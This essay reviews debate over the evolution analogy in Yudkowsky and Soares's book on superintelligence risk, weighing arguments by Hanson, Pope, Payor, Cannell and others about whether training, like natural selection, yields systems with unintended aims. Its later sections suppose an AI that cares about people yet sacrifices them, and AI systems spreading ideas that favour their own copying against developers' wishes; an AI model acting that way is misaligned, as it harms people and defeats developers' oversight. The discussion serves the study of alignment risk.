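Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Evolution is one of their main analogies, and most of the examples reviewers pick out concern food. Lawfare mentions cravings for ice cream and Doritos. The economist Robin Hanson lists ice cream, the sweetener sucralose, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson takes the lesson to be that knowing how a mind came about tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances.

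The desire for children supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less well than the taste for sucralose does. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness but provides none of the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Someone who satisfies a wish for a child by having one, however, also passes on half of their genes. An observer who knew only that humans evolved could probably have predicted that they would care about children, even if not that they would like artificial sweeteners.

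*Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a critical review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, restates the argument as evolution having tried to get people to have "a bunch of kids", an instruction they drifted away from as they became smarter. This version replaces fitness with children, which makes the number of children people want directly relevant. Because most people do want some children, it is easier to attack than the version Hanson describes, which would hold even if everyone wanted three.

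*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* says the analogy may hide more than it reveals, even though it shaped how the reviewer understood the book.

### Where the comparison with training breaks down

Developers choose what to train an AI system for, whereas nobody chose fitness as the target of evolution. So8res concedes that evolution can't want anything, but doesn't think this difference makes AI any safer, because an AI might regard its developers' wishes as equally unclear and unimportant. TekhneMakre changed position on this point during the dialogue with Cannell, and concluded that people can't strictly be "misaligned" with a process that has no plan for the future. They can still be "selection-misaligned", TekhneMakre's term for cases where a process selects very strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another.

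*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that the comparison between evolution and AI training should make people more hopeful about AI. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts, but the traits that selection favours change with the environment. Someone training an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion the same throughout, so the AI should be more likely to do what the training selected for. This difference is real, but the worry remains because a constant criterion cannot separate two aims that always earn the same score. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting children led to much the same behaviour, so even a constant criterion could not have favoured one over the other.

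Culture is another difference between humans and AI systems. Dynomight notes that many people have children because their parents raised them to value it, and would expect to want children less after growing up among people who thought babies were in bad taste. If so, upbringing deserves part of the credit that Cannell gives to genes. Dynomight sees no obvious equivalent that would keep an AI system doing what its developers intended. If AI systems did develop a culture, the ideas that spread best might be those that encourage their own copying, whatever the developers wanted.

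Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* goes further and rejects the analogy as evidence about training. Pope gave one reason in the comments on Soares's essay. Evolution could change only the genes that set up a brain's learning and rewards, and a person's values then formed during life, when evolution could not change them. Training adjusts the network itself, including whatever in it corresponds to values. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it, whereas an AI system will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

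James Payor replied that training has no direct access to a system's values either. Much like evolution, it keeps small changes that improve results, regardless of what they do inside the network. Payor also thought that ancestral people had ideas close to fitness, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family. God's promise of many descendants to Abraham in Genesis supports this, at least for the last few thousand years. Pope accepted that such ideas existed, and thought it no accident that people value them more than fitness itself. He added that fitness is especially hard to learn to want because its rewards arrive late and rarely.

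Developers can also test a system during training and adjust the process, whereas natural selection could not adapt human desires to contraception within a generation. How much this helps depends on whether the tests can detect an unintended aim that has so far produced the right behaviour.

### What a strong or a weak want would change

Suppose researchers found that people inherit a strong desire for children and that infertility, housing costs and the lack of a partner usually block it. Soares and Yudkowsky would still be right that people do not pursue fitness. But condom use would no longer show that evolution gave people only a desire for sex. The example would also be less alarming, because an aim close to evolution's target would have survived an enormous change in circumstances, and only practical obstacles would keep people from acting on it. This finding would support Cannell's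 argument more than any world population figure, since it would concern what people want rather than how many of them survive.

If the inherited wish is real but weak, the human case is a different kind of warning. The aim would be roughly right, but too weak to outweigh careers, comfort and spending more on each child. By analogy, an AI system could sincerely care about people and still sacrifice them whenever it cared more about something else. Soares fears something close to this from an AI that values goodness as people value fitness. Cannell could answer that a weak wish has been enough so far, since there are eight billion people. But for most of history sex led to births whether or not anyone wanted them, so past population growth is a poor test of how many births the wish alone would produce.
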